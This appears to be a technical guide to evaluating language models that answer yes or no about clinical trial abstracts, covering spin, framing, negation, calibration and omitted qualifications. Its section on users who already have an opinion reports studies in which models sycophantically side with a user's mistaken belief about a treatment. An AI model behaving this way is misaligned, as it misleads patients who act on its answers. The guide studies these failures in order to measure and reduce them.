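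The initial list is the weak point, because two evaluators will imagine different readers. Using the ten-item checklist as a template for every question makes the counts more comparable. Having two people write the claims independently also helps.

Software can help find these qualifications. *MAPLE* (2026), a framework for summarising abstracts of melanoma trials, uses one component to split text into smaller claims and another to judge whether the source entails them. Its developers caution that the scores depend on how well these components are calibrated. People can identify the relevant evidence fairly consistently. Two annotators who marked the same 20 abstracts agreed on which sentences held the evidence with a kappa of 0.80.

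### What abstracts themselves leave out

Many qualifications will be marked "absent" because trial abstracts often omit them. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (Laï-king and Paroubek, 2025) used experts' assessments of trial abstracts against CONSORT's checklist for abstracts, which includes eligibility criteria, the primary outcome, the effect size with its precision, and harms. Abstracts of trials on preventing depression in young people met 30% of the items, and abstracts of COVID-19 trials met 48%.

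Those percentages make the abstracts look somewhat worse than they are. For the depression trials, Laï-king and Paroubek counted an item as missing if the experts judged it "inadequately reported". That checklist also has separate questions on whether participants, the people delivering the programme and the people collecting data knew who was in which group, so an abstract that omits this information fails all three.

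Abstracts of dental trials often leave out important information. In *Reporting Quality of the Abstracts for Randomized Controlled Trials in Pediatric Dentistry*, only 4% of 200 abstracts covered harms adequately. *Reporting quality and spin in abstracts of randomized clinical trials* examined 24 trials of gum treatment and heart disease and found that 87% of the abstracts didn't explicitly name the primary outcome. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry*, which covered five leading journals over seven years, found that abstracts rarely reported some essential aspects of the methods and results. Abstracts in large medical journals may well be better, but a system for general use will also have to handle abstracts like these.

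The most worrying omission is information about harms. If an abstract doesn't mention side effects, the researchers may have found none, found some and left them out, or never looked, and a reader who sees only "yes" can't tell which.

Hedges may also already be missing from the abstract the model is given. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, to rate how strongly different sections of papers in eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In *Healthcare*, the most relevant of them, it was strongest in the abstract. The ratings come from one model and cover only one publisher's journals. Thelwall didn't compare them with human ratings, arguing that what matters is how a model reads the text.

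A model can also check an abstract for missing items by answering a yes/no question about each one. The best model Laï-king and Paroubek tested was 85% accurate when given five worked examples with explanations. Always answering "no" would have been right for 70% of the items in the depression trials, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. Most of the errors came from misunderstanding the question, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so a current model with clearer questions would probably do better.

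### When models broaden the claim

Even when an abstract states its limits, a model may drop them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a claim:

- A statement about particular patients becomes a generic, an unqualified statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce heart attacks".
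- The past tense becomes the present.
- A finding becomes a recommendation.

One abstract reported that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group, omitting the dose, the comparator, the duration and the lack of effect on body mass index.

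Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts in the study contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The summaries contained them more often, and most models produced even more of them when instructed not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Who wrote the summary | Broad conclusions, simple prompt | Broad conclusions, prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
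| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The researchers could set the temperature for only some of the models. For those models, the odds of a broad conclusion were about 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which is written for doctors, were not significantly broader than the articles they described, so summarising doesn't inevitably broaden conclusions.

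However, the measure is strict. Peters and Chin-Yee list a summary that changed "bariatric surgery was associated" with less cancer to "is associated", even though the summary kept the comparison and the restriction to adults with obesity. Few readers would act differently because of the change in tense. The study also didn't assess whether other evidence justified the broader claims. The percentages therefore measure how often models widened a claim, and the share of summaries that would mislead a doctor is probably lower.

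With one-word answers, the problem starts with the question, because a yes affirms the question as worded. A yes to "Do earplugs and eye masks reduce delirium?" is a general claim in the present tense. Asking "Did earplugs and eye masks reduce delirium in this trial?" instead makes the yes a much narrower claim.

Nobody seems to have repeated the summarisation study directly, but a follow-up examined how people and models interpret such claims. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate how widely 18 research conclusions applied on a five-point scale. Biomedical researchers rated the unqualified versions about half a point lower than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 rated them a quarter of a point higher than laypeople, and DeepSeek half a point higher.

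Peters and colleagues also asked how best to report a significant finding. Only 6% of people chose the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% preferred "This study suggests that...". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare version 52% of the time, though DeepSeek's choices mostly matched those of the humans. Each model answered 50 times, which measures its consistency but isn't equivalent to asking 50 independent readers. Still, a developer who uses a model to mark implied claims should check that it flags claims that are too broad.

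More recent models also add unsupported claims. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,800 summaries of clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the main failure for all three. Giving the models related facts from PubMed raised the average faithfulness score by 0.013. This improvement is almost certainly real (p < 0.0001), but a reader would almost certainly not notice it.

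### When the answer depends on the patient

Some questions have a usual answer that is wrong for particular patients. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) introduces CondMedQA, a test set of 100 such questions, each of which mentions a condition that changes the answer. For example, the usual antibiotic for Lyme disease is doxycycline, but the expected answer for a pregnant patient is amoxicillin. The answer to the yes/no question "Should a patient with Lyme disease take doxycycline?" would change from yes to no if the patient were pregnant.

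Parekh and colleagues also built a system that stores each medical fact with the conditions under which it holds. For instance, it links high blood pressure to the drug lisinopril unless the patient has narrowed arteries to both kidneys. For each question, a language model marks each condition as true, false or unknown for the patient described. The software then excludes any fact with a false condition, and a second model answers from what remains.

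| How GPT-5.2 answered | Exact matches on CondMedQA |
|---|---|
| From memory | 22% |
| With ordinary document retrieval | 44% |
| With the best competing method | 62% |
| With the new system, conditions ignored | 57% |
| With the new system, conditions applied | 82% |

Checking the conditions added 25 points, which is good evidence that it helps. The 22% score is weaker evidence that patient conditions make questions hard for GPT-5.2, because the model scored only 20.5% from memory on 400 medical questions that weren't chosen for such conditions. Exact matching also marks a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently from the reference answer.

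The test set has problems. A language model wrote the questions from pairs of Wikipedia articles, and the researchers checked them. When three annotators with medical expertise reviewed 30 questions, all three agreed on whether the answer was correct in only two-thirds of cases. Parekh and colleagues require every question to have a valid general answer, but one asks which antidepressant is unsuitable for patients with bulimia, and that question makes no sense if the mention of bulimia is removed.

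The system also accepts a fact when it is unclear whether the fact's conditions are met. That is reasonable in a test where the question mentions everything relevant. In real use, a patient may not think to mention a pregnancy, and the system would still suggest doxycycline.

CondMedQA asks for short answers instead of yes or no and doesn't use study abstracts, but an evaluator can adapt the idea. For the earplug trial, the evaluator would ask whether earplugs and eye masks reduce delirium after hip surgery, then repeat the question for a 40-year-old. Nobody under 65 took part, so the answer should change from "yes" to "not stated", and a second "yes" would mean the model failed to account for who was studied.

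### Which omissions matter

One could object that even a full paragraph leaves things out, and that a reader who needs every detail can read the paper. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that science communication sometimes needs broad statements.

The objection holds for omissions that wouldn't change anyone's decision. To find omissions that would, the evaluator can add the missing fact to the answer and ask whether a sensible user would then decide differently.

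When a hospital is deciding whether to give earplugs and eye masks to older patients after hip surgery, the lack of information on harms matters little, because earplugs are cheap and patients can take them out. Length of stay matters only if the hospital was counting on freeing up beds. It matters much more whether the nurses knew who wore the earplugs. If their expectations produced most of the difference in delirium, the hospital would be paying for something that barely works. For a blood-thinning drug, the missing information on harms could easily reverse the decision.

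It also depends on who is asking. A researcher sorting thousands of abstracts loses little from a bare "yes", since someone will read the selected papers in full. A patient who acts on the same word could lose a great deal.

The number of qualifications an answer omits is a poor measure of its danger, because omitting one fatal side effect is worse than omitting six minor limits. A clinician should decide which omissions would change a decision, preferably before seeing the model's answers, and the evaluator should count those separately. If the abstract doesn't give the missing fact, the clinician can consider what it could plausibly be. For example, if an abstract about a blood thinner doesn't mention bleeding, and a realistic bleeding rate would make the drug not worth taking, the omission counts as one that would change a decision.

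## Testing whether wording changes the answer

A model may give a supported answer and then change it when someone rewords the abstract or the question. To test the effect of rewording the abstract, an evaluator can ask the same question about two abstracts of one trial, one of which makes the treatment look better. To test the effect of rewording the question, the evaluator can keep the abstract the same and ask a positive and a negative version of the question.

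### How spin gets into an abstract

Spin is wording in a study report that makes a treatment look better than the results warrant. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that didn't confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field. Some authors leave out an outcome that showed no benefit, or present a secondary outcome as if it were the main one. Others report the figures correctly but draw a conclusion the figures don't support, or extend the result to patients who weren't in the trial.

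Spin often takes only a few optimistic words. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. In 20 of the 25, the spin included upbeat language about unfavourable results, such as calling a non-significant difference "encouraging".

### Two abstracts of one trial

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how spin affects 22 language models. It used 30 abstracts that contained spin, all from cancer trials that had found no significant difference in their primary outcomes. For an earlier experiment, other researchers had rewritten each abstract without spin, replaced the treatment names with letters, and asked clinicians and cancer researchers to rate the results. Yun and colleagues asked the models the same questions.

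One trial compared treatment A with comparator B in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The primary outcome was the time until the cancer got worse.

| | Abstract with spin | Abstract without spin |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the primary result | A was "as effective as" B | A was "not more effective than" B |
| Hazard ratio for the primary outcome | 0.92 (0.74 to 1.14) | 0.92 (0.74 to 1.14) |
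| Patients whose cancer shrank or stayed stable | 42.2% with A, 36.1% with B (p = 0.26) | Left out |
| Time until treatment failed | Left out | No significant difference |
| Deaths | Left out | 35.4% with A, 33.5% with B |
| Conclusion | A was "at least as effective", with results "slightly favoring" it | A was "not more effective" |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly patients in two groups reach an event. Here, 0.92 means that the cancer progressed at an 8% lower rate with A, but the interval runs from 26% lower to 14% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that A was better. It also didn't clearly show that A was as good, because a 14% higher rate might matter to patients and the abstract doesn't give the largest loss the researchers would have accepted.

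The correct answer to "Does A delay progression better than B?" is "no" for both abstracts. Spin can more easily influence the answer to a vaguer question, such as "Is A better than B?" Both abstracts report that responses to treatment lasted significantly longer with A, and PubMedQA's rule allows a "yes" for a significant difference in any outcome.

The study's main question was how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, the models' ratings were 3.38 points higher for the abstracts with spin, while the experts' ratings were only 0.71 points higher. All 22 models were more affected than the experts. A gap this large could easily change a yes/no answer, though Yun and colleagues didn't ask for one. For a trial of a cervical cancer test, GPT-4o Mini gave a 7 with spin and a 3 without.

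The comparison doesn't fully isolate wording, because the rewritten abstracts also report different results. The spun abstract of the cervical cancer trial highlights a difference among women with mildly abnormal smears (14.4% against 11.4%), while the neutral one gives the result for all the women (21.8% against 19.9%, p = 0.143). Different figures justify some difference in ratings, but the gap between the experts' ratings of the same spun and neutral abstracts was about a fifth as large as the models' gap, so the models were probably worse at discounting selective reporting.

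### Asking the model to look for spin

When Yun and colleagues asked the models directly whether each abstract contained spin, the average accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.97, while a few models gave every abstract the same label. Even the models that detected spin with an accuracy above 0.80 were more affected by it than the experts were.

The researchers then tried three ways of reducing the effect. The table shows how much higher the benefit ratings were with spin than without.

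| What the model received or did | Gap in benefit rating |
|---|---|
| The abstract alone | 3.38 |
| The abstract and the model's own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 |
| The abstract and the correct verdict on spin | 1.94 |
| Looked for spin first, then rated the benefit in the same reply | 1.14 |

Surprisingly, looking for spin worked better than being told the correct verdict. Perhaps looking for spin makes a model compare the conclusion with the primary result, which being told the verdict doesn't. Part of the improvement may also come from general caution. GPT-4o Mini's rating for the spun cervical cancer abstract fell from 7 to 4, but its rating for the neutral one also fell, from 3 to 2.

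The results were weaker on a larger set of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin, and no experts rated them. Average detection accuracy was 0.60, and the gap in benefit ratings was 1.99. Giving models their own verdicts barely changed the gap (2.00), and having them look for spin first helped less than it had with the cancer trials. GPT-4o may have left some spin in, which would shrink the gap and make detection harder.

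### Newer models and narrower questions

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones do well when the question names the primary outcome. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary endpoint (another term for primary outcome). The models could reply only "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE", and 96% to 97% of their answers were correct. When Windisch reversed the reported result with as few edits as possible, their answers matched the edited text 96% to 99% of the time.

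The study didn't measure spin, but 104 of the trials had missed their primary endpoint, and judging by the audits, dozens of those abstracts contained spin. The models still classified 96% to 98% of the failed trials correctly. Asking whether a trial met its primary endpoint is therefore probably safer than asking whether the treatment is beneficial. Nobody seems to have repeated the benefit ratings with current models, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from newer models and how much from the different question.

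One-word answers can also help find spin. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, which used the same 250 trials, compared models' answers from an abstract's conclusion alone with their answers from the whole abstract. OpenAI's o1 had an accuracy of 0.92 with the conclusion and 0.97 with the whole abstract. It classified ten failed trials as successful from the conclusion but not from the whole abstract. Six of those conclusions didn't mention the primary outcome, one reported a benefit in a subgroup, and one mixed primary and secondary outcomes. The other two were false alarms, in which o1 mistook the control treatment for the new one. This check takes little computation, and a system can use it to warn the user when the two answers differ, but it will miss spin that also leads to a wrong answer from the whole abstract.

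Outcome switching, another form of spin, is when researchers name one primary outcome in advance and report a different one. Software can look for it by comparing the two descriptions. Ajdovec and colleagues had small open models judge whether 2,496 pairs of outcomes matched. For example, "pain" doesn't match "pain severity and knee range of motion" because it leaves out half of the planned outcome. A vote of three models was right 90% of the time, although always answering "different" would have scored about 79%. The developer also needs the trial's registered plan to catch a switch, because an abstract may name only the new outcome.

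These checkers are also sensitive to wording. When Ajdovec and colleagues told the models that a reported outcome must include every component of the planned one, Llama 3 became stricter and recognised only 33% of the true matches, down from 58%.

An evaluator can test the effect of spin more cleanly than with the rewritten cancer abstracts by keeping every figure and changing only the description. Suppose the earplug trial had found delirium rates of 17% with earplugs and eye masks and 17.5% without. One version of the abstract could describe this as "no significant difference" and the other as "an encouraging trend towards less delirium". A model should answer "no" both times when asked whether the trial found a significant reduction.

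### Opposite questions about the same trials

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) kept the abstracts the same and varied whether a question was put positively or negatively (its framing). They made 6,614 pairs of questions by inserting treatments and conditions from 368 Cochrane reviews into templates such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each question from the abstracts of the trials in the review, with about five abstracts on average.

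The models wrote answers of about 150 words instead of one word. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labeled each answer by whether it meant the outcome was higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment. Two answers counted as agreeing if they got the same label. For a baseline, the researchers asked the positive question twice.

| Type of question | Agreement when the positive question was repeated | Agreement between opposite framings |
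|---|---|---|
| All questions in technical language | 76.2% | 72.0% |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| Questions within a four-turn conversation | 78.4% | 70.7% |

Even when the wording stayed the same, replies disagreed about 24% of the time. Opposite framings raised this to about 28%. Without the baseline, an evaluator would attribute all 28% to framing, roughly seven times the 4 percentage points it added.

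Some of the baseline disagreement may come from errors by the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was right only 66.7% of the time on a related test with five labels. Yun and colleagues didn't systematically check its labels against human labels. They argue that judging one short reply is easier than the related test, which required combining several abstracts. But "the same" and "uncertain" are easy to confuse, and two replies with those labels would count as a contradiction even if both would lead to a "no" under PubMedQA's rule. Random errors by the judge would tend to hide part of a real framing effect. If negative phrasing in a reply also misled the judge, however, some of the measured effect could come from the judge's errors.

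Framing reduced agreement for every type of question, with the largest drops for "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" These questions may steer the model more because they presuppose an answer. Asking how ineffective a drug is, for example, assumes that it doesn't work well. Technical and plain language gave similar results.

In the conversations, the simulated user first asked about effectiveness, then mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, then asked for confirmation that the treatment was safe or dangerous. Finally, the user thanked the model and said they had decided to take or avoid the treatment. The gap between opposite framings and repeated questions generally grew as the conversation went on, though not for GPT-5.1 or one of the medical models. Starting a new conversation for each question is therefore a sensible precaution for a yes/no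 system.

To test whether wording changes the answer, an evaluator has to compare the conclusions of the replies. Comparing their texts wouldn't have revealed the problem, because replies to opposite questions were almost as similar in wording as replies to the same question and cited nearly the same trials.

### What "no" means after a negative question

Suppose someone asks, "Do earplugs not reduce delirium?" and the model replies "no". The reply could mean "No, they don't" or "No, that's wrong". In conversation, people can usually ask which was meant, but a system limited to one-word answers can't explain.

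*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) shows how much this ambiguity can matter. The study gave 29 models short logic problems about words such as "probably" and "might", then asked whether a conclusion followed. When questions began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time. When they used "not correct" and "not valid" instead, it was right only 17.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 20.8%.

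A model that guessed at random would score about 50%. Scores near 20% suggest that the models usually treated "Is it not correct that...?" as a request to confirm the claim, as many people would. If so, many of these "errors" come from the wording of the question and the scoring rule. Clear negation also lowered accuracy, from 71.0% for "Is it true that...?" to 58.4% for "Is it false that...?" across all the models.

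Current models sometimes answer as if the word "not" were absent, even when the question is plain. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. When a model had answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the second 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model (52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5). The questions were open-ended and didn't concern medicine, so these rates don't carry over to yes/no answers about abstracts, but they are a good reason to include negative questions in a test.

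A developer can avoid much of the ambiguity by replacing "yes" and "no" with labels that state the finding, such as "reduced delirium" and "did not reduce delirium". If the system must answer yes or no, "Did earplugs fail to reduce delirium?" is clearer than "Did earplugs not reduce delirium?"

### Whether models lean towards yes

The evidence is mixed on the common assumption that language models are biased towards answering yes. The table shows results from Hasan and colleagues for questions without negation. A large difference between the two columns suggests that a model is biased towards one answer.

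| Model | Accuracy when the answer was yes | Accuracy when the answer was no |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.1% | 88.7% |

Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, answered yes to nearly everything. Sonnet leaned towards yes, GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards no, and the other two were balanced. The "no" problems used different kinds of logic from the "yes" problems, so part of each difference may come from one set being harder than the other. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning where they could.

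Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models leaned towards answering "no". Braun asked five models to classify English legal texts, either by choosing between two named options or by answering an equivalent yes/no question. GPT-4o chose the option equivalent to "no" 37% of the time when the options were named, but answered "no" 63% of the time when asked the yes/no question. The other four models also shifted towards "no" with the yes/no question. Four of the five also answered "no" more often when Braun asked whether they disagreed with a statement, even though "no" then meant that they agreed with it.

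An evaluator can mistake a model's lack of knowledge for a bias towards "yes". In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini correctly answered only 31.6% of the questions from written clinical guidelines for which the answer was "no". For example, it answered "yes" to a question about a treatment for neck pain that, according to the guideline, "provides no added benefit". Wang and Chen describe this as a bias towards affirmative answers, but their main tests gave models the question without the source, so the model may not have known what the guideline recommended.

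On their questions from Cochrane reviews, GPT-5 said yes slightly too rarely. Its precision and recall imply that it answered "yes" about 4,700 times, while 5,167 of the reference answers were yes. Its accuracy alone would suggest a lean towards yes, because it got 76% of the yes questions right and 65% of the no questions. An evaluator testing for a lean should therefore count how often the model gives each answer as well as how often it is right.

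Pairs of abstracts with opposite results reveal a lean towards yes more clearly than PubMedQA, where most answers are yes.

### Users who already have an opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, using health questions with established answers. In one version of the questions, the user said a doctor had recommended the treatment and asked how it worked. In another, the user had heard that the treatment worked but didn't believe it. The table shows how often the models' replies took the correct side on 27 questions about general treatments.

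| Model and material supplied | User's belief was right | No belief stated | User's belief was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, nothing | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1, one accurate document | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5, nothing | 85.2% | 81.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5, one accurate document | 96.9% | 98.7% | 98.7% |

Without a document, both models were right only two-thirds of the time when the user was wrong. The test had so few questions that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. An accurate document removed most or all of the effect of the user's error, which is encouraging for systems that supply an abstract.

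Providing documents didn't have the same protective effect in the framing study, where agreement fell even though the models were given the trial abstracts. The type of evidence may explain the difference. Amirshahi and colleagues chose documents that answered the question correctly and credibly, whereas several trial abstracts with mixed results make it easier for a model to favour the user's view. A developer can reduce the risk by extracting the clinical question from the user's message and passing only that to the model. For example, "My doctor says earplugs will stop me getting confused after my operation, is that right?" becomes "Did earplugs and eye masks reduce delirium in this trial?"

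### A procedure for finding unstable answers

An evaluator can combine opposite framings with repeated questions as follows:

1. Write a positive and a negative question about the same finding, such as "Did earplugs and eye masks reduce delirium in this trial?" and "Did earplugs and eye masks fail to reduce delirium in this trial?"
2. Ask each question five times, in separate conversations and with the settings that the live system will use.
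3. Swap yes and no in the answers to the negative question, so that "yes" always means that delirium fell. Leave answers such as "not stated" as they are.
4. Compare every pair of answers to the same question, then every pair made up of one answer to each question.
5. Send any abstract with inconsistent answers to a person.

In this invented example, the figures for disagreement within a framing are averages for the positive and negative questions.

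| Abstract | Positive question | Negative question, after swapping | Disagreement within a framing | Disagreement between framings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 yes | 5 yes | 0% | 0% |
| B | 4 yes, 1 no | 3 yes, 2 no | 50% | 44% |
| C | 5 yes | 1 yes, 4 no | 20% | 80% |

Abstract A passes. The answers for B are unstable however the evaluator frames the question. A person should read both B and C, but only C shows a framing problem, because its answer depends mostly on the framing. Taking the most common of the ten answers would give "yes" for C and hide that problem.

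Repeating the negative question is important. Suppose the probability of a "yes" is p for the positive question and q for the negative one after swapping. With only two possible answers, the expected disagreement between framings exceeds the average disagreement within them by:

(p − q)²

Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.7. Two answers to the positive question then disagree 18% of the time and two answers to the negative question disagree 42% of the time, an average of 30%. An answer to one question disagrees with an answer to the other 34% of the time, an excess of 4 points over that average. An evaluator who repeated only the positive question would compare 34% with 18% and report an excess of 16 points, mostly because answers to the negative question are less stable. Yun and colleagues repeated only the positive question, so their gap of about four points could be partly due to this instability.

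The formula also shows that a small excess can come from a sizeable shift. An excess of four points could mean that the probability of a yes changes by 20 percentage points on every question, or that the answers to 4% of questions reverse completely and the rest don't change. A developer needs repeated answers to each question to tell these cases apart. They might reword the prompt to address a general shift, but would send the few questions with reversed answers to a person.

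Small tests can miss a modest effect. If about a quarter of pairs disagree, as in the framing study, a test of 200 abstracts with one pair of each kind has a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the difference in disagreement rates between kinds. Reliably estimating a four-point difference would take well over a thousand abstracts. A developer can still use a small test to catch individual answers that flip when the wording changes.

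Ten requests per abstract may cost too much in everyday use. A live system can instead ask each wording of a question once and send conflicting answers to a person. The larger test gives an estimate of how many will need review. At the rate found in the framing study, it would be 28% of questions, but the rate should be lower for one-word answers about a single abstract than for the study's short texts about several trials.

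Agreement between repeated answers can be a rough sign of confidence, but an abstract with spin may mislead a model in the same way every time. An evaluator should therefore also run the procedure on neutral rewrites of some abstracts, keeping the figures the same. If the model consistently answers "yes" to the original and "no" to the rewrite, its answer depends on the abstract's wording, and rephrasing the question won't reveal that.

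## Measuring confidence and deciding when to withhold an answer

A user who sees "yes" can't tell whether the model gave that word a probability of 51% or 99%. If these probabilities are accurate, 49 of every 100 answers given at 51% are wrong, compared with only one of every 100 given at 99%. A system that records the probability of each answer can withhold the doubtful ones and send those abstracts to a person.

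Confidence here means the probability that an answer matches the reference answer. It differs from the certainty of the evidence, because a model can justifiably assign 99% confidence to a "yes" when asked whether a tiny, badly run trial reported a benefit.

### Three sources of a confidence figure

The answer probability is the measure of confidence that takes the least extra computation, because the model calculates it anyway. But many commercial services don't return it, and *Knowing When to Abstain* notes that OpenAI doesn't release it for its reasoning models. It is also less informative when a model reasons before answering. The reasoning has usually reached a conclusion before the model writes its final "yes", so the probability may be close to 100% even if the arguments for yes and no were closely balanced.

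A developer can also prompt the model to output a confidence score, for example from 0 to 100. This can be done with any model, but the score is generated text like the rest of the answer and need not match how often the model is right.

Confidence can also be estimated for any model by asking the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree. If the model answers "yes" four times out of five, its confidence is 80%. Asking five times costs about five times as much as asking once, and with two possible answers, the majority's share can only be 60%, 80% or 100%. That scale is too coarse to separate answers that are 90% likely to be right from those that are 99% likely.

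### Expected calibration error and confident errors

A model is well calibrated if its answers at 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time, its answers at 75% are right about 75% of the time, and so on. To measure this, evaluators sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the group:

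ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In this invented example, a model has answered 200 questions.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points | 0.075 |
| 75% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0 points | 0 |
| 55% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 10 points | 0.020 |
| All | 200 | 151 | 75.5% | | 0.095 |

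The model is overconfident at 95% and underconfident at 55%. ECE counts both as errors, so they don't cancel out.

The rate of confident errors is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly with confidence above some level, such as 80%. Here it is 20 out of 200, or 10%. These errors are the most dangerous because the user has no reason to doubt them and the software has no signal that they are wrong. If the test had contained only the 100 answers at 95%, the ECE would have been 0.15 and the rate of confident errors 20%.

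A low ECE isn't enough to make confidence useful. If the model had reported 75.5% for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence couldn't be used to choose which answers to withhold. Evaluators therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model in the table scores about 0.58, counting ties as half.

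### Stated confidence and answer probability compared

In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam. Each model chose a letter and stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to that letter. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, whether or not the answer was right.

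The answer probability separated right from wrong answers better for every model. The last two columns use the answer-probability cutoff that best separated the two kinds of answer.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, answer probability | Accuracy above the cutoff | Accuracy below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
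| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |

Bentegeac and colleagues chose each cutoff on the same questions they used to test it, which slightly inflates the results. They also tested only models from 2024 or earlier.

GPT-4o's best cutoff rounds to 100%. An answer with a probability of 97% would have fallen below it, in a group that was right only 66% of the time. A developer can therefore use these probabilities to rank answers but shouldn't show them to users as they are. In the yes/no task in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), nearly all the models also gave most of their probabilities close to 0 or 1, and these extreme probabilities were often wrong for the general-purpose models, Gemma and Llama.

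Agreement among repeated answers may also be a better measure of confidence than the confidence a model states. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, found that repeated sampling was better calibrated overall and that no prompt wording consistently improved calibration.

### Exam questions without a right answer

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models would become less confident when they should. They gave each model 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for an answer and a confidence figure.

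The first test added increasingly strong warnings to the prompt, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The second test replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". A confident error is a wrong answer with a stated confidence above 80%. The table shows results without any warning, then with the correct option removed.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE | Confident errors | Abstained, option removed | Confident errors, option removed |
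|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.040 | 3.4% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 0.119 | 18.0% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 0.171 | 22.2% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 0.193 | 24.8% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 0.489 | 49.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, and the other four were overconfident. Mistral was wrong half the time and almost always sure of itself.

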